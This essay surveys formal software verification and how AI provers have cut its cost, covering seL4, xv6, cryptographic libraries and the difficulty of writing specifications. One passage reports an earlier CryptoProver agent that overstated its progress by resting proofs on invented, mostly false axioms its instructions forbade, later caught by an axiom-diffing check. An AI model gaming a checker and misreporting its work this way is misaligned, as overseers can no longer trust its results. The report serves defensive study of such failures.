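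Experts can write an algorithm in a language designed for proof, prove that it meets its specification, and have a compiler translate it into ordinary code. EverCrypt, a cryptographic library that Firefox and the Linux kernel use, is written in a subset of F-star that compiles to C.

Some code generators also produce proofs about the code they generate. CAmkES, a framework for building systems on seL4, generates the code that lets two components communicate, along with an Isabelle proof that calling a function in another component works just like calling it directly. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, programmers never need to look at these proofs. So far, the complete process covers only one kind of connection between components.

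Formal verification works best when someone has already written down exactly what the code should do. Chakarov and colleagues note that most earlier verification projects implemented a published standard, such as a programming language or an encryption algorithm, whereas their own team had to work out much of its specification from the old engine's behaviour.

### Isolating the code that nobody has verified

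Another way to save proof labour is to arrange a system so that most of its code doesn't affect the property people care about. If the quadratic estimate is roughly right, proving a tenth of the code takes only about a hundredth of the effort.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

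Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer in stages. They first put all of it, including Linux, in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it let them divide the software into separate compartments joined by a few narrow channels. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, in a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own compartment.

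The security of this design depends on a theorem that no component running on seL4 can modify data unless the system's access policy allows it to. An attacker who takes over the camera therefore can't alter the mission software. They can send it false data, but the mission software checks what it receives. In 2017 the attackers tried again while the helicopter was in the air, with two test pilots on board, according to DARPA. They had all the source code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's compartment, but the attackers could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter.

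seL4's proof had been expensive, but Boeing didn't have to pay for it again, and most of the people who did the rebuilding were not verification experts. This weakens the claim that a shortage of experts must keep verified systems rare. A few experts can produce a proof that thousands of engineers then build on.

According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the method can enforce only properties that follow from how the components are connected, and it becomes less useful when a property depends on many components or on very large ones. seL4's proofs also don't cover timing channels, through which one program can learn another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack on drones that threatens systems built in the HACMS style.

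### What remains out of reach

The two more modest aims can be achieved without AI to cut the cost of proof. Conventional methods already prove memory safety for millions of lines of Rust, except in code marked unsafe, and they have produced deep proofs of kernels, compilers, cryptography and at least one heavily used authorization engine. A society could get many more verified critical components by paying more experts.

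The premise is much stronger for deep guarantees about most software. The AWS engine has about five lines of specification and proof for each line of code, compared with about twenty for the first version of seL4. Heiser's warning about such ratios gives reason to doubt that this reflects a fourfold reduction in labour. Even if it did, the quadratic estimate implies that a team could verify a program only twice as long with the same labour. Large applications that change every week remain far beyond that. Most of the C and C++ code already in use is also far beyond it, and would need rewriting before it could benefit from Rust's checks.

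Redesigning systems around small verified cores would make many of these proofs unnecessary, but only where the aim is to stop a fault in one component from damaging another. A browser could put each website in its own compartment, so that a malicious page couldn't read what a bank's page displays. But a flaw in the code that handles the bank's page could still expose the customer's account, because both are in the same compartment. Isolation also wouldn't correct a payroll program that miscalculates tax.

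## What AI has done to the cost of proof

Deep proofs of large programs have been too expensive because people had to find the invariants, prove the lemmas and repair both after every change. Language models can now do much of this work. They still make many mistakes, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a developer can let a model keep trying until a proof passes.

### Propose, check, try again

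Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a small example from Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for cryptographic proofs. One function subtracts a final height from a current height, compares the difference with a fixed maximum, and returns whichever is smaller. The theorem is that, if the current height is greater than the final height, the function never returns more than the difference between them. A model receives the code and the theorem, and the work might go like this:

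1. The model writes a proof with two cases. If the difference is smaller than the maximum, the function returns exactly the difference. Otherwise it returns the maximum, which is no larger than the difference.
2. Lean rejects the proof. The program's numbers can't be negative, so its subtraction fails whenever the final height is the larger number, and the proof treated it as ordinary subtraction.
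3. Lean's error message shows what is left to prove, namely that the current height is not less than the final height.
4. The model adds a line pointing out that the theorem already assumes this, and Lean accepts the proof.

The failed attempt is invented, but the accepted proof does run along these lines. An AI prover called Aleph produced it in February 2026.

People can trust the result without trusting Aleph, because Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

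A model's success at writing proofs depends heavily on the error messages it gets. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write and verify an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor. With Rocq, the agent finished within 30 minutes, producing 1,859 lines of verified code and proof with no human help after the initial requirements. With Dafny, it ran out of time. Fang and Xiong think the difference is that Rocq shows exactly what remains to prove, while Dafny's solver often timed out. They compared only one run of each, so this is weak evidence. If they are right, the advantage of automated tools described in previous sections may partly reverse when a model writes the proof, because the model can use the detail that makes proof assistants exhausting for people.

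There is a simple formula for what all this trying costs. Suppose each attempt costs c, including the check, and succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. Let E be the expected cost of getting a proof. The first attempt always costs c, and with probability 1 − p the work is back where it started, so

E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives E = c/p

As a hypothetical example, if each attempt costs $2 and one in twenty works, a proof costs $40 on average. A failure costs only $2 because no person has to find the error. If someone did, a model that fails 95% of the time would be nearly useless.

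Real attempts are less independent than this. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that asks a model for a whole proof and, if it fails, sends the same prompt again. With a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the method proved 30 of 100 lemmas from seL4 in five tries each. If every try had the same chance of proving any lemma, thirty tries would have proved about 88 of them, but they proved only 40. The model evidently could prove some lemmas easily and had almost no chance with others. Error messages help because they make the next attempt different from the last.

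Statements about software are often false because software has bugs, and a false statement can't be proved. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, examined seven proofs that still failed after they had tried all their techniques for helping the solver, and found that all seven statements were false. Their agents now test a proposed invariant on random inputs before trying to prove it.

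### From single lemmas to modules

In 2023, a research system called Baldur used a language model to write whole Isabelle proofs and revise them using the error messages. By 2025, general-purpose coding agents could attempt much more than single proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an experiment from that year in which its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalize in Lean a 2009 paper about concurrent programs, and acted as the agent's "project manager". The agent got about halfway, with 2,535 lines of Lean.

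The author suspected that doing the work by hand would have been faster. Most of the agent's mistakes needed only a small hint to fix. But it occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Lean reported no error, because a definition can be consistent without being the one the author wanted. These mistakes took an expert a long time to fix.

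*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on proofs from real systems. Its 849 tasks came from eight projects that people had already verified with Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and several kinds of storage. Each task kept the specification and the statements of any helper lemmas, but not the proofs. The original developers' proofs averaged 54 lines per task. Each model worked without human help in an ordinary coding agent, with a short prompt, access to Verus and a tool that detects tampering with the task.

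OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, solved 17% of the tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, from September, solved 81%, and its Opus 4.5, from November, solved 94%. Memorization doesn't explain this, since Opus 4.5 also solved 93% of the tasks from a project whose code was not yet public. Dividing the average cost of a task by the success rate gives c/p, the amount spent for each finished proof:

| Model | Helper lemmas supplied | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per finished proof |
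|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | yes | 17% | $0.80 | $5 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 50% | $1.30 | $3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 81% | $5.60 | $7 |
| Opus 4.5 | yes | 94% | $13.70 | $15 |
| Opus 4.5 | no | 87% | $52 | $60 |
| Opus 4.5, hardest project | no | 41% | $96 | $234 |

GPT-5 produced the cheapest proofs but completed only half the tasks. Guaranteeing a whole program requires proving every lemma, so the hardest lemmas account for much of the price. The bottom two rows cover only tasks for which people had used helper lemmas, which the model had to come up with itself. In the hardest project, a controller for managing groups of servers, the average task came with over 2,000 lines of specification. Even there, $234 is probably less than a verification expert would charge for a day.

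A module is harder to verify than a function because its invariants have to suit every operation. VeriStruct, a 2025 system that automatically plans the invariants, writes the proofs and repairs rejected ones, verified ten of eleven data-structure modules and 128 of their 129 functions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) reports that result and describes more difficulty with a doubly linked list, a structure that Rust's ownership rules make awkward. With a person pointing out what it had missed, Claude reduced the number of unproved assumptions from 75 to 11 but could not eliminate the rest.

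Published results on seL4's lemmas look much worse, but the models were old or small. Ahn and colleagues used a method that searches for earlier proofs with a similar structure. With GPT-4.1, it proved 69 of 100 lemmas in one group and 33 of 100 in a harder one. They tried only the small Qwen model on the hardest group, and it proved 7 of 23. No person helped with the proofs. GPT-4.1 came out in the same month as o4-mini, which Opus 4.5 beat by 77 percentage points on the Verus tasks. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would do on seL4.

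### Whole libraries and an operating system

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an AI system called CryptoProver, running Claude Fable 5, to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The library's earlier verification had taken three people five months. CryptoProver didn't change the library's code. The messaging app Signal uses the library, but the proof doesn't cover Signal's messaging protocol. It also doesn't show that the cryptography is secure, or that an attacker can't learn a key by timing the code.

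The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. People gave CryptoProver the contracts for the library's public functions, a trusted collection of mathematical facts, and a list of which parts to prove in which order, and some of this material came from the earlier verification. The five months are also calendar time, and nobody recorded the hours worked. Still, CryptoProver wrote every proof and all the specifications between the public contracts and the mathematics, and its proofs were about half as long as the human ones. For another cryptographic routine, ChaCha20, people wrote a specification from the published standard, and CryptoProver proved the code correct in 15 minutes for $4.14.

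The agent in an earlier version of CryptoProver got around the proof checker. It claimed to have finished 97.1% of the library, but 11 of its "proofs" rested on axioms it had made up, and 10 of those axioms were false. Verus accepted the axioms because verifiers accept any axiom without proof. The agent had added them although its instructions forbade new axioms. A separate program solved the problem by comparing the list of axioms before and after each round and rejecting any addition. The same model, given a fresh start, then proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

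A developer can therefore leave the proof entirely to a model, but must keep the model from changing the theorem or the assumptions. Wesselink and colleagues lock the approved contract together with every definition it uses, since changing a definition could weaken the contract.

Other projects report similar savings. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. The seL4 team's figure was $362 per line, or $127 for a repeat of the project, although that included writing the kernel, and cryptography is easier to specify. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that agents made assurance 20 to 40 times cheaper for a collection of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The agents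 wrote both the code and the proofs, which covered 49,280 proof obligations.

The best comparison with seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than the 7,500 lines of C that the seL4 proof covers. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6 in 102 days with Claude Code, starting from only an idea. If both worked on it every day, that is 0.56 person-years, about a twentieth of the 11 that went into seL4 itself.

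The theorems differ, so this ratio is rough, but the xv6 proof was harder in some respects. Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind. The proof covers the compiled machine code, so it doesn't have to assume that the compiler works, and it accounts for multiple processor cores, interrupts and power failures. It implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. But it doesn't guarantee that the system will respond at all, or that one program's secrets can't leak to another.

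Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked out the overall plan and were heavily involved in designing the abstractions and specifications. Their prompts came to about three times the length of their paper. They did not read the proof, which runs to 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel's code, compared with roughly twenty for seL4. A proof that long would have ruled out the project if people had to write it, but the length made little difference here.

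AI has also taken over more of the intellectual work. Klaus and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AI provers handled routine lemmas well, but people still had to find the loop invariants. This was a serious limitation because invariants had taken about 80% of the effort in seL4's first proof. By November, Wesselink and colleagues had verified 37 published algorithms in Dafny, with over 74,000 lines of code and proof, using Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 agents that proposed their own invariants.

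Nineteen of the 37 algorithms were verified within a day of being recorded. For one of these, Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up the points of a network, people only chose the problem and watched. Others stalled for weeks, and an algorithm for finding weak points in a network took 123 days. The delays usually came from the solver rather than the mathematics. In one proof, hiding definitions that the solver didn't need eliminated 36 timeouts. People still reviewed the contracts and sometimes suggested a change of strategy.

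### Thirteen million lines of mathematics

The largest AI-written proofs are in mathematics. In August 2026, agents running an unreleased Claude model completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

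The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of the theorem statements and their dependencies, which let dozens of them work on different parts. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. Anthropic reports that the run used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. That is over 400 tokens for each line of the finished proof, far more than a line of Lean contains, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, checking and failed attempts.

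The Fermat agents had a different kind of guide, a proof that mathematicians had already published. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no proof until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove it in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean ran the checker and confirmed the proof the next day, Hindustan Times reports.

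Both proofs are about ten times as long as the one for xv6, so length alone is no longer a reason to think a program can't be verified. But mathematics is easier in other ways. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and everyone has agreed for centuries on what it says, while the Verus tasks came with 498 lines of specification on average. The theorem also stays the same, whereas a program's specification changes whenever its users want something new, and then part of the proof has to change too.

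Programs also tend to have bugs when the proof begins. Verifying xv6, which students had studied for years, uncovered 11 bugs in its code and one in the official model of the processor. Whoever tries to prove such a program correct has to notice that the theorem is false, find out whether the error is in the code or the specification, and fix it before continuing.

### Repairing old proofs

If maintenance eventually becomes the main burden of verification, making the first proof easier to produce solves only part of the problem. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives the clearest report of AI repairing a proof. Ochem is the product chief of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK. Seven years earlier he had verified some code for moving data safely between areas of memory. The code had not changed since, but the newest version of the prover could no longer find the proof.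 He expected the repair to take several days and had kept putting it off. After a short discussion of strategy, an agent repaired the proof in about an hour, then adjusted it so that the prover's time limit could drop from 600 seconds to 120.

AdaCore has an obvious interest in this story, but the changes are public and the prover accepts them. The task suited an agent well because the code was known to be correct, the old proof showed why, and the prover identified each step that no longer worked. Similar solver failures had delayed the AWS team's deployments.

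A new feature can do more damage by breaking existing invariants, as seL4's reply capability did. Ochem's example doesn't test whether an agent could work out replacements for them.

Proofs may also become cheap enough to discard and redo with each release. If a team released a new version of a library like curve25519-dalek every week and had CryptoProver prove each one from scratch, the cost would be 52 × $467, or about $24,000 a year, which is less than a proof engineer's salary. This estimate assumes that the public contracts stay the same and that every version is as easy to prove as the one Sun and colleagues tried. They regard the maintenance of AI-written proofs as an open question.

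### Does the AI have to be superhuman?

To remove most of the labour of proof, AI has to write proofs faster and in greater volume than people can, and it already does. Without AI, three engineers could not have written the proofs for curve25519-dalek in half a day, and two researchers could not have typed 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days, let alone correctly.

AI does not have to be better than the best experts at finding proofs, at least for code like this. People had already proved the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench and an earlier version of the theorem about curve25519-dalek. Such proofs were rare because they took so much tedious work, very little of which required an idea that no expert could have had. AI doesn't have to be reliable either, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs. Many copies of a model as capable as a competent proof engineer would be enough, provided someone can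 afford the cost, c/p, of proving the hardest lemmas.

Very large programs could be an exception. If effort grows with the square of a program's length, a twentyfold reduction in effort lets the same people verify a program only about four and a half times as long. At the rate of the xv6 project, a million lines would take over 12,000 person-years. Models could do most of that work, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design the structure of their proof themselves, and if this human share also grew with the square, human effort would again limit the size of programs that could be verified. To avoid this, AI would have to divide a large system into parts and find the invariants that connect them. Good verification experts can do this for a kernel, so the ability isn't superhuman, though nobody has done it for a system of a million lines. The Fermat project is encouraging, since the agents organized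 almost 30,000 theorems with little human direction, but they had a published argument to follow.

AI can lower the cost of proof without being better than people at working out what they want. In the xv6 and curve25519-dalek projects, people decided what the top-level theorem should be and did much of the planning, while AI wrote the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* makes a similar distinction, arguing that AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but that this alone has not made them easier to trust.

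## The argument that most software has no specification

AI could verify xv6 and curve25519-dalek because people were able to state what it meant for each of them to be correct. According to the specification argument, the makers of most software can't write a coherent statement of correctness that the people involved agree on, because nobody has decided what the software should do in many situations. On this view, extra labour wouldn't produce such a statement, so if proofs took little effort, engineers would verify the compilers and kernels and then find little else to prove.

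How much AI could help depends on why most software has no specification. AI that writes quickly could supply specifications that are missing because writing them is tedious, but it would still need people's input where they have not decided what the software should do.

### The objection of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made an early version of the argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), though they mainly criticized proofs of programs. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, retelling and reusing its proof, and that nobody would do that with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also predicted that an automatic verifier would never report success on a complex real program. That prediction has failed, since a checker accepted the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof, which nobody had read.

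Their remarks on specification have held up better. A person who wants a program starts with an informal idea of what it should do, and the program is formal, so someone has to get from one to the other by an informal step. Writing a specification only moves that step to between the idea and the specification, and a proof still can't check it.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in mind, or change the specification because of what they have learned from the program. Suppose a payroll program rounds overtime down to the nearest quarter hour, and somebody writes the specification by reading the code. The proof will succeed, but the employer won't learn whether rounding down was right. Partial independence is still useful.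 The AWS team took much of its specification from the old authorization engine, but comparing the two on live requests still exposed seven mistakes.

Finally, they contrasted algorithms with production software. An algorithm's specification is short, stays the same for decades and is useful anywhere, while a real system's specification is often about as long as the system, changes daily or even hourly, and suits only one organization. Their extreme case was the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for uphill and downhill. They also cited an estimate that over half the code in production systems consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition. Calling all of that code unverifiable goes too far, because one can prove that an error message appears exactly when a payment fails,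 though not that customers will understand it.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that year, later wrote that the critique made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them. He objected most to the choice it offered between engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only the most naive supporters believed in.

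### A compiler and a browser

The best-known modern statement of the argument is an essay from Galois in which aliens demand a verified GCC, and humanity delivers it at enormous expense. In a second story, the aliens demand a verified web browser. The experts ask what a web browser is, formally, but nobody can tell them, including the people who built Chrome, and humanity is lost. Galois sees reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for browsers, word processors or even the PDF document format, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has written one yet.

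The essay lists five characteristics that the most useful formal specifications tend to have:

- **Mathematically clean.** Fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write it.
- **Easy to reason about.** People or tools can study the specification instead of the system.
- **Encapsulated.** The system has a clear inside and outside, and the specification describes what happens at the boundary.
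- **Broadly agreed upon.** Designers and users accept that the system should match it.
- **Stable under change.** Small changes to the system mostly leave it alone.

A compiler does well on all five. It translates one program into another, and Wayne sums up CompCert's specification as a promise never to miscompile. That promise stays the same when engineers add an optimization. A browser's specification would have to cover fonts, screen sizes, video, extensions and badly written pages that people still expect to open, and it would need revising with every new feature. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *PLSE Research* also note that browsers lack simple specifications.

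However, the difference is one of degree. *Topological Differential Testing* (Ambrose, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) notes that even verifying a C11 parser is an ill-posed problem, because the standard is ambiguous prose. Anyone verifying GCC would also have had to settle some questions about what the standard means. Galois also acknowledges that compilers and kernels are easy to specify only with today's techniques, which took half a century to develop. Other kinds of software could become easy to specify too.

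The essay's evidence about ordinary software comes from its author's work with clients. A client asked for the specification of a giant system may produce two slides or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. There are also manuals, tests, regulations and the team's unwritten habits, and no two of them match. When Galois reports that the system differs from the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago.

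Writing a formal specification with the client is also difficult. The client often hasn't considered whether the system should allow a particular behaviour, or what else allowing it would entail, and grows impatient with the questions. Galois suggests that designers and engineers rarely have a view of the whole system because they rarely need one. Most systems follow some specification in their core functions, but outside that core it is unclear what should happen, or whether the designer should care.

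### Is this file a PDF?

PDF should be an easy format to specify, because it has an official standard, an industry association that maintains it, and many programs that read it. DARPA chose it as the test case for SafeDocs, a programme begun in 2018 to make electronic documents safer to open. But the standard is 1,000 pages of English with over 70 binding references to other documents (DARPA, 2023). *The Arlington PDF Model* (Wyatt, 2021), a presentation for the PDF Association, lists errors, ambiguities and unstated assumptions among the standard's problems.

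Files that break the PDF standard cause more trouble than the standard itself. If a document won't open, its recipient will probably blame the PDF reader, not the program that created the file. Developers therefore make their readers repair faulty files, and each reader does it slightly differently. *Blind Spots* (2023) gives an example. The standard requires the word "endobj" at the end of an object, but a reader called MuPDF sometimes checks only the first letter, so it would accept "eXXXXX" and the user would never notice the error.

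Ambrose and colleagues measured how far programs that read PDFs disagree. They ran five of them on about 239,000 PDFs from US government websites and counted any error message as a rejection. Caradoc, a strict validator, accepted 21% of the files, while the other four programs accepted between 95% and 99%. All five accepted 42,075 files. Another 172,796, over 70% of the total, passed every program except Caradoc.

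More than 21% of the files may have been valid. *Caradoc* explains that its developers deliberately narrowed the syntax of PDF to avoid common errors and wrote a formal grammar for the narrower version. Programs also sometimes print an error message but still accept the file. Of the 261 files that only one program seemed to accept, the others had accepted 212 while printing an error.

The four lenient programs all accepted about nine files in ten, but two programs can accept the same file and read it differently. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes 532 groups of test files, built around points where PDF programs might reasonably differ. The researchers kept a group if at least two programs produced different images or different text from the same file. Some differences come from features the standard permits. For example, a PDF can attach replacement text to what it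 draws, so a person may see one sentence on the page while a program that extracts the text gets another.

Galois says that, for most files in a large collection, experts can't say whether they are good or bad. Other SafeDocs results suggest that this is too pessimistic. For one exercise, PDF experts assembled 100,001 good files and 100,001 bad ones, according to *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022). A file counted as good if it was valid or had faults with only one sensible correction. But the experts could leave out doubtful files, so this doesn't show that they could classify a file picked at random.

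Ambrose and colleagues also found that the programs' behaviour could substitute for a written rule. They counted a file as invalid if at least two of four programs rejected it, and tried this test on 120 files, 82 of which broke the standard. Of the files it flagged, 92% broke the standard, and it caught 97% of all the files that did. So PDF developers agree on more than they have written down. But most of the files were deliberate violations, which may have made them easier to catch. A rule for accepting files also doesn't determine what the page should look like.

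SafeDocs did settle some open questions. DARPA reports that participants proposed 117 clarifications to the PDF standard and that the standards body had approved solutions for 88 by June 2023. Some were very small, such as one confirming that a pair of angle brackets with nothing between them is a valid empty string (Wyatt 2020, *A SafeDocs update*). But Wyatt adds that handling real files while meeting customers' expectations is beyond what a format specification can do. Galois spent several years formalizing PDF, and by its own account the result neither describes what existing readers do nor establishes what they should do.

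The problem is not limited to PDF. *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench* (Menon and Woods, 2023) mentions two widely used programs that interpret the headers of web requests differently, which lets an attacker extract private files.

### Two specifications that block each other

Engineers might be able to specify a large system by specifying its parts and joining the results. Wayne shows why this is difficult with an example of two blinking lights, X and Y. Each specification requires its light to change at every step. If both hold, the lights always blink in unison, which is rarely what anyone wants. The usual remedy is to let each specification include steps in which its light doesn't change. The lights can then blink at different rates, but the specifications no longer guarantee how soon either light will change.

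Things get worse if the lights share a flag. Suppose the flag must be on after X blinks and off after Y blinks. Each specification also has to forbid all other changes to the flag, since otherwise the flag could take any value at all. Now let the flag be off, and let X try to blink:

1. X's specification requires the flag to turn on.
2. Y's specification lets the flag change only when Y blinks, and then only to off.
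3. No step satisfies both, so X can never blink.

If the flag starts on, light Y can never blink. Each specification is sensible by itself, but together they permanently disable one light. An engineer can fix this by rewriting both specifications to allow for each other, but has to know the details of both to do it. The conventional advice, which Wayne repeats in *Some thoughts on software expertise*, is to write one big specification instead.

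This makes coherent specifications of large systems harder to write, but it isn't evidence that people don't know what they want. The designer of the lights knows that both should blink, but lacks a formula that expresses this. Finding one is skilled work that AI might do.

### Undecided, or only unwritten?

The railway payroll is a poor example of missing intentions for the same reason. The railway had to pay its staff, so somebody had decided each of the 3,000 rates. Collecting them in a formal document would be extremely dull, but AI can do that kind of work cheaply.

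Sometimes people know what they want but can't define it. Wayne gives the example of software that should distinguish parks from birds. Anyone can tell them apart and can teach the difference with pictures. But the pictures are only examples, and turning the idea behind them into a formula is very hard.

Other questions have no answer until somebody asks them. Wayne takes the requirement "all messages are logged" and asks whether the system may log a message twice, whether it may later remove one, and what should happen if the server explodes halfway through logging. A manager who has never considered the last case might still answer at once that losing a message is unacceptable, and it seems reasonable to say that this manager had the intention all along. Another manager might first have to weigh the cost of a backup system, and would be forming an intention only then.

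A manager with no preference is less of a problem than the argument suggests, because a specification can leave a question open. The earlier definition of sorting, for example, allows invoices with the same date to come out in any order. But leaving questions open can make verification harder. Donaldson describes languages for programming graphics processors whose designers deliberately left the precision of arithmetic loose, to suit many present and future chips. A program in these languages therefore has no single correct image, and he concluded that nobody could verify a compiler against so loose a specification. He instead tested compilers by rewriting programs in ways that should not change the image and looking for large differences.

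The correct handling of broken PDF files is hard to specify because the developers of different readers have chosen different ways to repair them. An AI could document every reader's behaviour perfectly and still not know which one to call correct.

So the claim about undecided intentions is true of parts of many systems, but it explains less of the shortage than Galois implies. Its evidence about clients is one company's experience, not a survey. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, gives a plainer explanation, that verification is rare because writing and maintaining a formal model has cost more than it returned. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, calls specification the Achilles' heel of verification and describes writing one as largely a social process. Yet it estimates that 8 to 10 large specifications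 of core infrastructure, such as operating systems and databases, would take only 100 to 120 person-years in total, or 10 to 15 each. If the estimate is roughly right, infrastructure lacks specifications mainly because nobody has paid for them.

### Easier than proof, but easy?

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist who expects AI to make verification mainstream, answers this argument in *Prediction* (2025) by saying that writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand." The seL4 project supports his claim. Its abstract specification took four person-months, while its proof took 20 person-years, or 60 times as much work. Excluding the work on reusable tools and libraries, the proof still took 33 times as much.

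But researchers mostly chose to verify software that was easy to specify, so finished projects make specification look easier than it would be for other software. The comparison is also with proofs that people write, and when CryptoProver can prove a library correct for $467, a few days of an engineer's time on the specification may cost more than the proof. Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly, though he expects AI to help there too. An earlier defence of formal methods held that any practising engineer could learn the mathematics of specification, but Donaldson has found the work harder than that.

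Others see the hard questions as a benefit, because a team that has to answer them ends up with a better design. Donaldson gives the example of SPIR-V, an industry-standard language that graphics programs pass through on their way to the processor. Its rules about loops and branches were ambiguous and sometimes contradicted what the designers had meant. His group and engineers at Google wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, the test suites, a checking tool and the judgement of experts. Each mismatch revealed a fault in at least one of them. The work led to a new concept that made the rules much simpler, and the simpler rules became part of the official specification.

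The designers of SPIR-V had intentions that they failed to express in its official specification, and formalizing the text helped recover them. But they had a specification to correct and experts willing to spend time on it. A company with an old stock-control system may have neither. If its staff can work around the system's oddities, they may reasonably prefer not to hold the meetings needed to specify it.

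New software could avoid some of this if its designers made it specifiable from the start. Eric Drexler, a writer on future technology, proposes in *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* that AI replace existing systems from the bottom up, so that nobody has to formalize their old bugs. He points out that users already accept moderate changes in every new release, and says AI could help them explore the options when they want something new, though people would still make the choices. Galois doubts that starting a system with a rigorous specification is usually worth the cost.

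PDF shows another limit on starting afresh. SafeDocs produced tools for simpler, safer subsets of existing formats, and a reader that accepted only such a subset would be much easier to verify. But if the subset were as strict as Caradoc's, the reader would report errors in nearly four in five of the government files. Converting the old files wouldn't avoid the problem, because the converter would still have to interpret each broken file.

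Finally, some large systems have clean specifications, so size alone doesn't make software impossible to specify. Donaldson, who is working on a verified system for running language models, notes that a model computes its next token as a well-defined mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. Software that does this for thousands of users at once uses many complicated optimizations, all of which should leave that function unchanged. Computer arithmetic rounds its results, so the specification also has to set a limit on numerical error, though that is a much narrower problem than defining what a browser should do. But Donaldson calls such a clean specification unusual for a large system, and this one doesn't cover whether the model's answers are true or useful.

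Galois expects that once proofs take little effort, engineers will verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." That point is a long way off, since according to its essay, almost none of the compilers, microkernels and similar components in use today have been formally verified. Engineers can also prove that a browser meets a partial specification, such as never corrupting its memory, without defining what a browser is.

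## Guarantees that need little specification

A partial specification covers only some of a program's properties. People who expect verification to spread can therefore accept that most software has no full specification but argue that it rarely needs one. This argument is strong only to the extent that people can state useful properties without first working out everything the software should do.

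### Properties every program should have

Some behaviour is wrong in almost any program. Neither a payroll system nor a video player should ever write outside the memory it has set aside or use memory it has already released. An engineer can define these errors once and use the definition for both.

A short statement can still need a long proof. If a program reads element i of an array with n elements, numbered from zero, the requirement is 0 ≤ i < n. But i may come from a calculation in a distant part of the program, and the proof needs invariants that connect the two. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) notes that detecting violations automatically takes sophisticated analysis, and that a bug in the analysis can invalidate the guarantee. A proof assistant reduces that risk because one general checker handles every kind of argument. Finding the invariants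 is the sort of work AI has made easier.

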